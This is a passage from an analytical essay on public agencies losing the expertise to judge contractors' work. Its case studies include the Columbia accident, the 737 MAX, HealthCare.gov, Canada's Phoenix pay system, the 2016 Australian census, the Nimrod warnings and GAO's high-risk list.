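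Columbia broke up over the United States on February 1, and all seven astronauts died. According to the Board's executive summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the foam had breached the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing from the inside.

### The engineers who wanted photographs

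NASA still had some people who could recognize the problem. The Debris Assessment Team could not predict the damage without knowing where the foam had hit, so it wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. NASA and contractor staff made three separate requests for pictures. The pictures would have given managers evidence that did not depend on Boeing's model.

Ham asked several managers, but not the team analyzing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for images, and then had the military's preparations stopped. The team's members then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, but they wanted the images because they could not yet tell how serious the damage was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. He later accepted the conclusion that the flight was safe.

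Managers did consult one NASA expert, Calvin Schomburg, who assured them that any damage would be a maintenance issue. Schomburg knew about tiles but was not an expert on the carbon material at the front of the wing, and the Board found that managers failed to distinguish between the two. An organization with few specialists may easily make this mistake, because recognizing the limits of someone's expertise takes some knowledge of the field.

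Schedule pressure probably explains the managers' lack of curiosity at least as well as lost expertise does. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent staff a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002, the schedule had no slack. Foam had also come off the tank in October 2002, and if managers had now treated foam loss as a danger, they would have had to fix it before the next flight. Ham reread the case for flying after the October incident and called it "lousy", but the Board concluded that the program was worried more about the schedule than about Columbia. Managers had also seen years of harmless foam strikes and learned not to expect a disaster.

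The Columbia accident is therefore good evidence that an agency can end up judging a danger by its contractor's account of it, but weaker evidence that NASA could not have done otherwise, because its own engineers had doubts and knew what information would settle them. The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss could similarly have corrected the Nimrod safety case.

### Boeing had lost experts too

An agency that depends on a contractor's knowledge also depends on the contractor keeping it. When Boeing moved its shuttle engineering staff from California to Texas in 2001, about 80 percent of the 500 engineers refused to go, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the company had to hire and train replacements. Responsibility for Crater, a model used to predict debris damage to the shuttle's tiles, moved later, and Columbia's last flight was the first for which the Houston team alone was responsible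 for running it.

Boeing denied that the move had weakened its staff. Steve Oswald, who managed its shuttle program, said the company had worked hard to pass on what the California engineers knew and now had a stronger team that was closer to its customer. Some Huntington Beach engineers told investigators they would have reached a different conclusion. Oswald replied that in that case they should have come forward during the mission.

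Oswald added a more specific defense. He said the California engineers would also have judged the front edge of the wing safe, but would have warned NASA that the foam might have caused catastrophic damage to the tiles. Although this would have been the wrong reason to worry, the warning might have persuaded managers to ask for photographs, which could have revealed the real damage.

The newspaper published its article before the Board's report came out and relied partly on unnamed sources. The Board partly supported Boeing, noting that interviews suggested the Houston analysts' training was of high quality. But it found that they did not yet understand the model as well as a more senior team would have, and that they made too little use of their California colleagues, partly because of contractual arrangements.

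NASA could have compensated for this only if it had noticed. The analysis still carried Boeing's name, and the engineer was certified to use Crater. The managers who accepted his results did not ask who had produced them or consult the experts in California.

### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

Unlike a buyer, a regulator doesn't pay for the work and can't take its business elsewhere. But it still has to decide whether the work is safe, often using information from the company that wants approval.

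The US Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling until 2010. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the agency's resources and technical expertise had not kept up as the industry moved into deeper water. Government salaries made it hard for the agency to compete with oil companies for engineers. In an Interior Department review that the commission drew on, almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought they had received too little training, and some said they relied on company representatives to explain the technology at the sites they were inspecting.

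The agency's rules had fallen behind as well. Shortly before the explosion, the crew misread the results of a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is sealed against oil and gas. MMS did not require the test or specify how to interpret it, so even a diligent inspector would have had no official standard to apply.

Money mattered at least as much as knowledge. MMS also collected the government's revenue from drilling, and the commission found that the agency had put this revenue ahead of safety. It also found that many of the decisions by BP and its contractors that raised the risk of a blowout had saved them time. MMS is a better example of a regulator that failed to learn a new technology than of one that forgot what it knew.

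### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of its work certifying Boeing aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel thought that a regulator could safely delegate a great deal if it stayed sufficiently involved.

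In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a minor system, then changed it during development so that it could move the tail much further and operate at lower speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers at the agency said they did not.

Two of Boeing's technical pilots had also deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. After an investigation, the House transportation committee put much of the blame on commercial pressure, because Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model. A more knowledgeable regulator might have caught the deception, but lost expertise at the FAA caused neither the deception nor the rush.

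### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair during production, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. They also failed to make the required record of the removal. An auditor checking whether the aircraft's paperwork was complete could have missed the problem, because no record showed that the bolts needed inspection.

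In 2025 the safety board put the main blame on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers. It also found that the FAA had contributed, because its audits and enforcement had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with documenting the removal of parts.

After the accident, an FAA team examined Boeing's production line. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, the *New York Times* reported in March 2024. The FAA had supervised Boeing all along, so it could probably have found many of these problems earlier. In June the agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told a Senate committee that it had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. In October the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

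Whitaker's admission concerns where the FAA chose to send its inspectors as much as a lack of skill. The FAA stationed more of them in the factories and limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. In September 2025, it again let Boeing issue some of the certificates that declare individual aircraft safe to fly, with Boeing and FAA staff taking alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. The following month, it raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month.

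Also in September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations from around the time of the accident. The agency said that in one violation, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague thought it did not meet the standards.

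## How public IT systems are launched when the agency cannot judge readiness

Before a public agency launches a new computer system, somebody has to decide that it is ready. The officials who make this *readiness decision* have rarely used the system, so they rely on test results, outside reviews and reports from the people building it.

### What goes into a readiness decision

Suppose the bridge agency has bought an online system that lets trucking companies apply for permits to drive heavy loads over its bridges. A week before launch, the head of the agency has three reports. The contractor reports that 95 percent of the functions are finished. In tests, each of the ten steps in an application, from opening an account to printing the permit, worked in 95 percent of trials. An outside consultant writes that the system is ready, apart from a few remaining risks.

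The system may be unfit to launch even if all three documents are accurate. If each of the ten steps works 95 percent of the time and failures at different steps are unrelated, only about 60 percent of applicants (0.95<sup>10</sup>) will get through all ten. The unfinished functions could be as minor as a help page or as serious as the check that a bridge can carry the truck. The consultant may have spoken only to the project team.

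Somebody who had built such systems would ask for an end-to-end test, in which testers complete whole applications as a customer would, and would ask what happens when thousands of people apply at once. If the results were poor, the agency would have to decide which of its launch criteria it could waive. It can safely launch without a help page, but telling a harmless omission from a dangerous one takes much the same knowledge as setting the criteria. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the launch and enough information to know when to do so.

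### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the US government to run an insurance marketplace for states that did not set up their own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) was given the job and planned to open the marketplace's website, HealthCare.gov, on October 1, 2013. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which audits CMS's parent department, later interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out what went wrong.

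CMS hired CGI Federal to build the core of the system, which decided what applicants were eligible for and enrolled them. Only four companies had bid, and CMS found only CGI's proposal technically acceptable. Another company, QSSI, built the account system and a hub that checked applicants' details with other agencies.

The project also needed systems integration, the job of making the parts work together. An adviser recommended hiring an integrator, but CMS's technical leaders believed CMS was already filling that role. CGI's managers said the lack of a true integrator left them with work outside their contract. CMS staff and contractors later said few people at CMS had the experience to integrate a project of this size. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked who had led the project, staff named four different divisions, and several named posts that were vacant.

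The consequences showed in the account system. QSSI expected many visitors to look at insurance plans without opening an account, using a tool called "anonymous shopper", so it planned for less traffic. CMS postponed the tool shortly before launch. The tool would have required an account anyway, so QSSI had based its estimate on a misunderstanding.

CMS did not always follow its contractors' advice. In early 2012 CGI warned that its staff had little experience with the MarkLogic database, but CMS told CGI to use it. CGI never hired enough specialists, according to staff at CMS and MarkLogic. QSSI used the same database without reporting the same trouble.

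CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. TurningPoint Global Solutions, a consulting firm, wrote 11 highly critical technical reports, which went only to technical staff. McKinsey, another consulting firm, gave its recommendations only to senior officials. The deputy chief information officer, the project's chief technician, said that technical staff did not know about McKinsey's findings. The staff best able to understand the technical problems therefore saw different warnings from the officials who were best placed to delay the launch.

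In July 2013 an early and fairly simple part of the site, which let people open accounts, failed. A week after its planned launch, CMS found 105 defects in it. In August CMS added 60 staff to the 51 already on the project. About a month before the site's launch, CMS's leaders asked to see the insurance application working, but CGI showed them pictures of the screens instead. CGI later gave two successful live demonstrations, but a demonstration for a few people shows little about how a site will perform when many people use it at once.

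As the launch date approached, CMS delayed the Spanish-language site, the small-business site and several other functions. On September 24, its chief information security officer warned that the core system had not had enough security testing. Three days later, the head of CMS signed a six-month authorization to operate it on condition that the testing happened afterwards. CMS already had full authorizations for the hub and the account system, so every part of the system now had a valid authorization, even though the parts had arrived too late for CMS to complete an end-to-end test.

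On September 26, CMS officials discovered that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. A contractor rented planes to fly in equipment and more than doubled the computing capacity in about three days. A CMS technical official then told the head of CMS that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

The site began to fail within two hours of opening. It had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times the number expected, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day. Adding computers could only partly help, because the software was badly inefficient. CMS later found that some operations sent more than 100 requests to the database when one or two should have been enough.

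BioCentury's *GAO*, a news report on findings by Congress's auditor, the GAO, puts allocations for HealthCare.gov and its supporting systems at $840 million. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) concluded that CMS undertook the work without effective planning or oversight. GAO testified that CMS eventually refused to pay the contractor CGI about $267,000, or 2 percent of its fees. Another company took over the core system in January 2014 for $91 million, and by June the cost had passed $175 million, partly because CMS had added requirements.

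### The Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government wanted to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. In 2009 the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that controls spending, approved C$155 million to build and introduce new software called Phoenix. The public services department ran the project and hired IBM to help. In 2012 IBM estimated that the work would cost C$274 million.

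The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that the three executives in charge responded to the gap of C$119 million by working with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. The department did not consider asking the Treasury Board for more money. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, to an employee who has been standing in for a superior. They also decided not to test some functions, and cut the time between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. They did not recalculate the savings they expected from the system.

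The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions the department had said Phoenix needed at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed the department's tests, and the department had not retested them. It had also never tested the system as a whole.

A pilot in one department was the best way to find out when Phoenix would be ready, because it would have shown how the system performed in practice while the old one still paid everyone. In June 2015 the executives canceled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects. These problems were good evidence that Phoenix was not ready, but fixing the defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch, so the executives went ahead without one.

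Each department using the Phoenix pay system filled in a checklist on its readiness, and the public services department summarized the answers in reports called dashboards. In February 2016 the dashboards rated the departments ready, even though departments had reported in their checklists that hundreds of employees might get the wrong pay or none at all. The public services department could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the dashboards' measures.

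Two outside firms also reviewed the project. The executives approved the questions that the first firm, S.i. Systems, would ask and the people it would interview, all of whom worked on the project. S.i. Systems concluded that Phoenix was ready to launch, despite its concerns about security and contingency plans. The Treasury Board's staff hired the second firm, Gartner, because other departments were worried. On February 11, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch.

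The deputy minister, the department's most senior official, could have stopped the project, but his only information about it came from the executives. On February 18, they told him that everything was ready and did not mention Gartner's warnings. The department had planned four internal audits of Phoenix, any of which could have given him a second opinion, but it carried out none. More than 30 deputy ministers and their associates had attended a briefing in January, but that meeting had no power to challenge the decision. The auditors found no record of anyone formally making the decision.

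Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24, 2016, and in the other 67 on April 21. About 30 percent of employees had errors in their April 6 pay, and a year later 51 percent did. By June 2017, overpayments and underpayments totaled more than C$520 million.

### The 2016 Australian census

The Australian Bureau of Statistics expected millions of households to fill in the census online on August 9, 2016. IBM had worked on the previous two censuses, and the bureau hired it again without an open tender. According to Government News, the bureau had first spent a long time trying to build its own system, then found it could not scale the software up. Alastair MacGibbon, the prime minister's cyber security adviser, reviewed the episode and thought the bureau had been overconfident in its abilities.

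Attackers often try to disable government websites with denial-of-service attacks, which flood them with traffic. *The conduct of the 2016 census*, the report of an Australian Senate inquiry, shows that the Australian Bureau of Statistics had planned for this. In its July 2016 risk plan, the bureau rated the danger "high" before precautions and "medium" after them. The main precaution was IBM's "Island Australia", an arrangement for internet providers to block all traffic from abroad. IBM tested it on August 5 and told the bureau that it had "worked exactly as expected".

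In a written answer published by the Parliament of Australia, the bureau's officials said tests had shown that the system could handle 1.5 times the expected load. They had not independently tested its protection against attacks, because they thought IBM's assurances were reasonable. The bureau seems to have been good at the part of the problem closest to its own expertise. According to iTnews' *Geoblocking wasn't enough to secure Census*, MacGibbon said the load from real households was almost exactly what its officials had forecast.

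On census night, a small attack from abroad got past the block and made the site unavailable at 7:33 p.m. IBM restarted its two routers, the devices connecting the site to the internet, but one of them did not reload its settings. According to The Register (2016), this happened because IBM had never tested switching the router off and on again. Meanwhile, a faulty graph appeared to show data flowing out of the system, and the bureau feared that somebody was stealing census returns. No returns were stolen, but the bureau kept the site closed for about 43 hours.

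IBM blamed the internet provider Nextgen for leaving open a route through Singapore. Nextgen replied that it had used the same settings as in IBM's successful test of August 5. If Nextgen was right, IBM would have got a good result whether or not the route was open, which was also the weakness of the scans of the Boeing 787 batteries.

iTnews' *ABS told to end 'cosy' IBM lock-in after Census fail* quotes MacGibbon's conclusion that the bureau had become dependent on IBM and had no effective way to monitor it. If IBM emailed that the protections worked, "the ABS took comfort". MacGibbon still held IBM responsible for the protection because the bureau had never released it from that duty.

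CIO's *Has the ABS learnt anything from its e-Census DDoS debacle?* reports that the head of the bureau said it had identified the risk, rated an attack as likely and its impact as extreme, and documented its precautions. The census board then received a report that the remaining risk was acceptable. He wanted the bureau to go beyond "form filling and administrative compliance".

IBM's contracts for the online census were worth A$9.6 million, about 2 percent of the census budget. The bureau expected the outage to cost an extra A$30 million, according to The New Daily (2016). IBM apologized and reached a confidential settlement with the government. More than 96 percent of households eventually completed the census, according to the Australian Treasury's *Statement on the MacGibbon Review* (2016), about the same share as in 2011.

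### What a competent reviewer could have seen

In all three cases, a competent reviewer inside the agency could have found good reasons to delay or scale back the launch, even though no reviewer could have predicted exactly what would go wrong.

| System | Grounds for objecting before launch | What nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov | 105 defects in a simple component; no end-to-end test | How many people would visit on the first day |
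| Phoenix | Failed tests not repeated; a canceled pilot; no way to process retroactive pay | How many employees would get the wrong pay |
| Australian census | No independent test of the protection; no restart test of the router | When an attack would come, and that a graph would mislead staff during it |

Some of Phoenix's problems could be seen with hardly any technical knowledge. The pay system's savings depended on a new pay center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where 460 pay advisors were to handle the pay of employees from 46 departments. Before the move, an advisor handled an average of 184 employees' files. The government expected 200 at Miramichi, and 400 once Phoenix arrived. By July 2015 the department knew that advisors there were handling only about 150. The center could therefore handle about 69,000 files, but it already had 92,000, and another 92,000 were due to arrive with Phoenix.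 Handling them all at 150 files each would have taken about 1,230 advisors, so Phoenix would have to make each advisor nearly three times as productive as soon as it arrived.

Judging readiness in the Australian case took a little more expertise. Nextgen had offered IBM its own protection against attacks. IBM turned it down, partly because the product needed four weeks to learn normal traffic patterns and might have mistaken the census-night rush for an attack. Those reasons are plausible, but judging whether they are good takes knowledge of network security. The bureau only had to know enough to see that it shouldn't rely on IBM's word alone. It could then have paid another firm to judge IBM's reasons and test its protection, as Steven Kelman, the former US procurement chief, would have recommended.

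The other two projects show the limits of that remedy. CMS and the Treasury Board's staff in Canada both hired outside reviewers, whose warnings turned out to be right. But the agencies still needed people who could understand the warnings and get others to act on them. S.i. Systems's review shows the risk of letting the people under review control what an outside firm sees.

### Deadlines and withheld bad news

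Fixed dates, rather than lost or missing expertise, could also explain these launches. Some HHS and CMS staff feared that a late HealthCare.gov would help the law's opponents in Congress repeal it. CGI did not ask for more time, because the White House had publicly committed to October 1 and CGI believed CMS would not move the date. If CGI was right, even an excellent reviewer might not have changed the outcome.

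The deadline was more flexible than many people thought. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, but some staff mistakenly believed it also required the website to open on October 1, 2013. CMS had launched the website for an earlier program, Medicare's drug benefit, three weeks late. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no sign that CMS's leaders seriously discussed a delay.

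The Canadian government partly created its own deadline for launching the Phoenix pay system by saving on staff early. It moved pay work to Miramichi before Phoenix was ready, and many experienced pay advisors chose not to go. In January 2016, the department told deputy ministers that a delay would be risky because it lacked the money and the advisors to keep the old system running.

The Australian bureau could hardly move census night at the last minute, which made early testing more important. The fixed date does not explain why the bureau failed to commission an independent test in the months before. According to MacGibbon, the bureau may have ruled out commercial protection services because of how it read the law on who could handle census data. The bureau disputed this.

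Another possibility is that the people in charge would have acted sensibly if they had known the truth. This fits Phoenix's deputy minister well. It fits HealthCare.gov in part, because CMS technical staff avoided passing on bad news, thinking they would succeed in the end. But an experienced official will ask for test results if a briefing omits them. And by the summer of 2013, CMS officials had heard so many negative reports that they were no longer alarmed by them, and those without technical backgrounds found it hard to tell how serious the problems were.

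The Phoenix executives had been warned about the system's problems. The Auditor General of Canada concluded that they did not understand the importance of the warnings, and doubted that they fully understood the extent of the problems. They may instead have understood well enough and taken the risk. Documents and emails show what the executives knew and what they told others, but are weaker evidence of whether they understood how the defects would affect people's pay.

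Lacking expertise is different from losing it. The work was new to both CMS and the Australian bureau. CMS had probably never had many people who could integrate such a system, and nothing in the reviews suggests that the bureau had once been good at defending websites. CMS did lose knowledge during the project, because 30 of the 45 senior posts in its marketplace office were vacant at some point and one had seven different occupants. It also left expertise unused, since its chief technology officer and chief information officer had no part in developing the site. The clearest loss was in Canada, where the government gave up experienced pay advisors. They understood pay rather than software, but they could have said at once what would happen without retroactive pay.

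### ArriveCAN and later audits

Canada's ArriveCAN app, which travelers used to submit health and customs information during the pandemic, followed the same pattern. In February 2024, Canada's auditor general estimated that the app had cost C$59.5 million, but the border agency's records were too poor for an exact figure. She also found that the agency had released 177 versions, often with little or no record of testing. In June 2022, one version wrongly told about 10,000 travelers to quarantine.

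The agency had also relied heavily on contractors, who cost an average of C$1,090 a day, compared with C$675 for an equivalent government employee. One of them, GC Strategies, helped write the requirements for a C$25 million contract that it later won. In June 2025 the auditor general reported on 106 contracts that 31 federal organizations had given the company, and found that the organizations had often paid without good evidence that it had delivered the work. They often could not answer the last of Kettl's three questions, what the buyer has bought.

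Australia's statistics bureau only partly improved after 2016. Less than a year before the 2021 census, the national auditor found its cyber security measures only "partly appropriate", according to iTnews' *Census 2021 cyber security measures only 'partly appropriate', audit finds* (2020).

Auditors tend to investigate projects that went badly, so none of this shows how often an agency that cannot judge readiness launches a system that works.

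### How quickly the failures showed

HealthCare.gov's faults were obvious the morning it launched, and Phoenix's within weeks, whereas a bridge agency might not discover a bad flood calculation for decades. Faults that are exposed quickly are also easier to repair. CMS and its contractors worked with outside experts to get HealthCare.gov working for most users within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrollment period. The government later created permanent digital teams.

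Phoenix shows that a government can discover a failure quickly and still be slow to fix it. The number of pay errors grew for at least a year after everybody knew about them, and the government no longer had the advisors who used to correct such errors.

Launch also tests only the parts of a system that people use. Customers could not tell that HealthCare.gov's core had missed some security tests. In Australia, households had submitted more than two million census forms before the site went down. If nobody had attacked the site that night, the census would probably have counted as a success, and the bureau would have had one more reason to trust IBM's assurances.

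## When the loss was seen and reported but not repaired

CMS received 18 documented warnings about HealthCare.gov, and Gartner told Canadian officials that Phoenix might not pay people correctly. Organizations that lose technical expertise are often warned about the loss too, which is a problem for the claim that losing expertise makes the loss hard to notice. That claim needs to specify who failed to notice, since someone saw the loss and reported it.

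### Unseen losses, unweighed warnings and accepted risks

Suppose a senior engineer at the bridge agency realizes that its reviewers now find 20 percent of the faults in the contractor's designs, down from 60 percent. She writes to the head of the agency to ask for more experienced reviewers. He already has staffing requests from every other office, and a chart showing that recorded faults have halved. He turns her down because he can't tell whether she is right, which makes hers an *unweighed warning*.

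If the engineer had retired before she noticed anything, nobody would have written to him, and the agency would have had an *unseen loss*. Or he might understand her, believe that 120 faults a year will end up in the bridges, and decide that spending the money on guardrails would save more lives. That is an *accepted risk*. His decision may be good or reckless, but he knows the risk when he makes it.

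| | What the files should contain | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen loss | No warning from before the failure, even from specialists | A test or audit that reveals the loss |
| Unweighed warning | A warning, and a reply that ignores its substance | Someone who can explain it, or evidence a layperson can judge |
| Accepted risk | An estimate of the danger set against the money or time saved | More money or time, or a penalty for the person deciding |

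Few officials write down that they chose savings over safety, so the absence of an estimate from the files is weak evidence that they didn't. An official with a savings target also has a reason not to look closely at a warning that would stop him from meeting it. How officials respond when circumstances change can therefore help show whether they understood the danger. Those who ignore warnings for years and then act as soon as something goes visibly wrong probably had not grasped it, while those who act only once somebody else offers to pay probably had.

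Discounting a warning can be reasonable. Suppose one agency in five has lost its ability to review designs, and staff complain about declining expertise in 90 percent of those agencies and in half of the others. A complaint raises the probability that an agency has lost this ability from 20 percent to only 31 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.58). These figures are invented, but most large organizations do have unhappy specialists, so complaints can be common even where expertise has not declined.

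### The Nimrod warning of July 1998

The RAF's own safety inspectors warned about the Nimrod fleet eight years before the loss of XV230. Two of the service's most senior officers, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff and the Air Member for Logistics, ordered a review in 1997, and the Nimrod Airworthiness Review Team delivered it on July 24, 1998. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's Review, quotes the team's main findings. Staffing was low, experience was declining and morale was poor, as flight safety surveys over the previous two years had also found. The force was trying to fly as much as ever with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. The team traced most of its other concerns to a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and demands that were steady or rising.

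Officials who met to discuss the report that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". A briefing note in October expressed regret that some of the report reflected crew-room gossip rather than facts.

The ministry then kept cutting. In 2002 it accepted McKinsey's advice to cut staff in its logistics organization by 20 to 40 percent. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had carried out the 1998 review, also disappeared. Meanwhile the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demands on the Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept them in service longer than planned. When Haddon-Cave visited RAF Kinloss in 2008, staff raised many of the same concerns.

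The reply of September 1998 is a typical response to a warning that nobody has weighed, because its objection was to the kind of people who were complaining. The demand for better evidence was reasonable, but the ministry could have gathered some itself. Haddon-Cave found that in the following years managers neither tracked trends in fuel leaks nor analyzed past failures of the hot-air ducts.

Money also mattered, and the ministry knew it was asking the fleet to do more with less. But in Haddon-Cave's account, savings targets and constant reorganization distracted officials from safety; they did not weigh the danger of a fire and accept it. The leader of the Nimrod team told Haddon-Cave he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him.

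The 1998 warning mainly concerned the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Work on the safety case did not begin until 2001, and the team did not predict that the ministry would fail to check BAE's work. The team saw conditions in which oversight was likely to weaken, which is easier than seeing that it has weakened.

### The dispute over when the decline began

Critics of Haddon-Cave argue on a campaign website that he dated the decline about ten years too late. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* attributes the decline to a 1987 RAF policy and claims that senior staff regularly received internal audits and reports of the damage during the 1990s. According to *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, the RAF cut its direct airworthiness budget by 28 percent three times in a row from 1991. If each cut applied to the remaining budget, 37 percent would have been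 left (0.72<sup>3</sup>). The critics also object that the date determined who got the blame, because Haddon-Cave criticized officers who served after 1998 and praised some who served before.

Official documents support part of this. In 1992 the RAF's Director of Flight Safety sent a review of the Chinook helicopter fleet to the Chief Engineer and the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff. In his covering letter, which *Chinook Airworthiness Review Team (CHART)* quotes, he wrote that the way the RAF organized the fleet, and its "lack of resources", were "not a healthy recipe" for keeping the Chinook airworthy. So senior officers had received a similar warning about a different aircraft six years before the Nimrod report.

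Haddon-Cave's own evidence also shows that the loss of experienced staff began before the government's 1998 defense review. The Nimrod team reported declining experience in July 1998 and cited surveys from the two years before. Haddon-Cave treats the review as the start of the upheaval, which is reasonable only for the reorganizations and the 20 percent savings target.

It is harder to confirm that the 1987 policy was the cause. The critics cite internal audits from 1988 and 1996 and *Hercules Airworthiness Review Team (HEART)*, a 1997 review of the Hercules transport aircraft. A run of reports on different fleets could mean that one policy was damaging them all, or that several were short of money for separate reasons.

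If the critics are right, more people knew about the decline, and for longer, than the Nimrod Review suggests. The critics also allege on their website that in December 1992 a senior officer threatened to dismiss civilian staff if they kept complaining about waste and breaches of airworthiness rules. If that happened, at least one manager understood the complaints well enough to want them stopped, which is closer to accepting a risk than to failing to notice it. But the allegation comes from the campaign itself, and the events it describes took place years before work began on the Nimrod safety case.

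Warnings can also get lost when their recipients change jobs. Haddon-Cave notes that military promotion depends on a series of two-year postings. An officer who took up a post in 1998 might never have heard of a letter his predecessor received in 1992.

### What NASA did with its warnings

When NASA's leaders cut the shuttle's staff, they had expert advice on both sides, so an administrator who could not judge the engineering himself had reasonable grounds for either choice. In 1995 the agency's safety advisory panel said that the Kraft committee's description of the shuttle as mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also describes two more reassuring reviews. An outside review in 1994 found that earlier savings had come mainly from efficiencies, and NASA's own workforce review then concluded that the agency could cut another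 5,900 NASA and contractor staff without compromising safety.

During a shuttle launch in July 1999, a small pin came loose inside an engine and ruptured its nozzle, and damaged wiring caused a short circuit. The crew was unharmed, but NASA asked a team of government, military and contractor experts to examine the shuttle program. Henry McDonald, the director of a NASA research center, led the team, which reported to the head of NASA's Office of Space Flight in March 2000.

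NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report to Associate Administrator* (2000) praised the workforce's skill and noted that NASA had handed operations to a contractor without a major incident. But it warned that staff cuts were eroding the procedures that kept the shuttle safe. Some technical areas were staffed only "one-deep". During a recent check of the fleet's wiring, a shortage of skilled people left critical inspections to quality staff who had never worked with wiring. The team also found that past successes, such as the 19 earlier times that pins had come loose without rupturing a nozzle, had made NASA too comfortable with risk.

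It wanted NASA to rebuild the workforce mainly with its own employees and to make its safety staff independent overseers again instead of "safety auditors". It noted that the safety advisory panel had already reported similar workforce problems and that they remained.

NASA had started to act before the report arrived. Li (2001), testifying for GAO in *Space Shuttle Safety*, told a Senate subcommittee that NASA ended its downsizing of the shuttle program in December 1999, after concluding that the cuts had left it with too few people to oversee its contractor adequately. NASA therefore recognized the problem more than three years before the Columbia accident, which is direct evidence against the idea that an organization can't see its own loss of expertise.

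Between 1995 and 1999, the shuttle program shrank from about 3,000 NASA staff to about 1,800. By July 2001 NASA had added 191 new employees and transferred in 33 others, less than a fifth of the number lost, even before counting further departures. Training could take two years, electrical and electronic engineering was still short of people, and experienced staff were still retiring. The Columbia Board counted 1,718 NASA employees on the program in 2002. If that count is comparable with the 1999 figure, hiring had not kept up with departures.

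The government also knowingly spent less on equipment. In its budget request for 2002, NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion on shuttle upgrades over five years, but a year later it had cut the plan to $1.220 billion. NASA used some of the money meant for safety upgrades to cover rising operating costs. Five senators complained that the budget strategy was "dangerously inadequate" to ensure safety.

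The people who set the budget seem to have accepted the risk of cutting upgrades, since they had the warnings and chose to stay within a fixed total. The decision to cut staff looks more like a case where NASA received a warning but did not weigh it. The safety panel had objected since 1995, but NASA changed course only after the frightening launch of 1999 and a series of studies. Managers who did not know how much experience the program had lost may then have thought that hiring a few hundred people would solve the problem.

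Even following all of the team's recommendations might not have saved Columbia, because the team listed the external tank, which later shed the fatal foam, among the parts it had not had time to examine in depth. A specialist in aerospace policy told the Columbia Board that linking budget changes directly to safety problems would be difficult, according to Government Executive's *NASA needs management overhaul, shuttle investigators told*.

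### Thirty-six years on the high-risk list

The longest-running public warnings about government contracting are in GAO's high-risk list of troubled federal programs. The list has included contract management at the Energy Department and NASA since 1990, the Energy Department for a record of inadequate oversight and NASA for ineffective systems for overseeing its contractors. Congress and the heads of both agencies receive the warnings.

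The warnings had some effect. In 2003 a GAO official credited NASA with "noteworthy progress". In 2013 GAO narrowed the Energy Department's listing to its largest projects and to contracts in the two branches responsible for nuclear weapons and for cleaning up old nuclear sites, according to GAO's *DOE's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*. Both agencies are still on the list. In the latest edition, from February 2025, neither was among the three areas that had got worse, according to GAO's *U.S. Government Accountability Office High Risk List*.

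Newer findings from the nuclear cleanup program more closely resemble the bridge agency's problem. Cleanup contractors run "assurance systems" to find and correct their own mistakes, and the department's field offices judge whether these systems are effective. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined selected field offices and found that the department had never defined "effective" or set criteria for it. GAO could not tell how the offices had reached their conclusions. In August 2026, the department agreed to all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to set measurable criteria.

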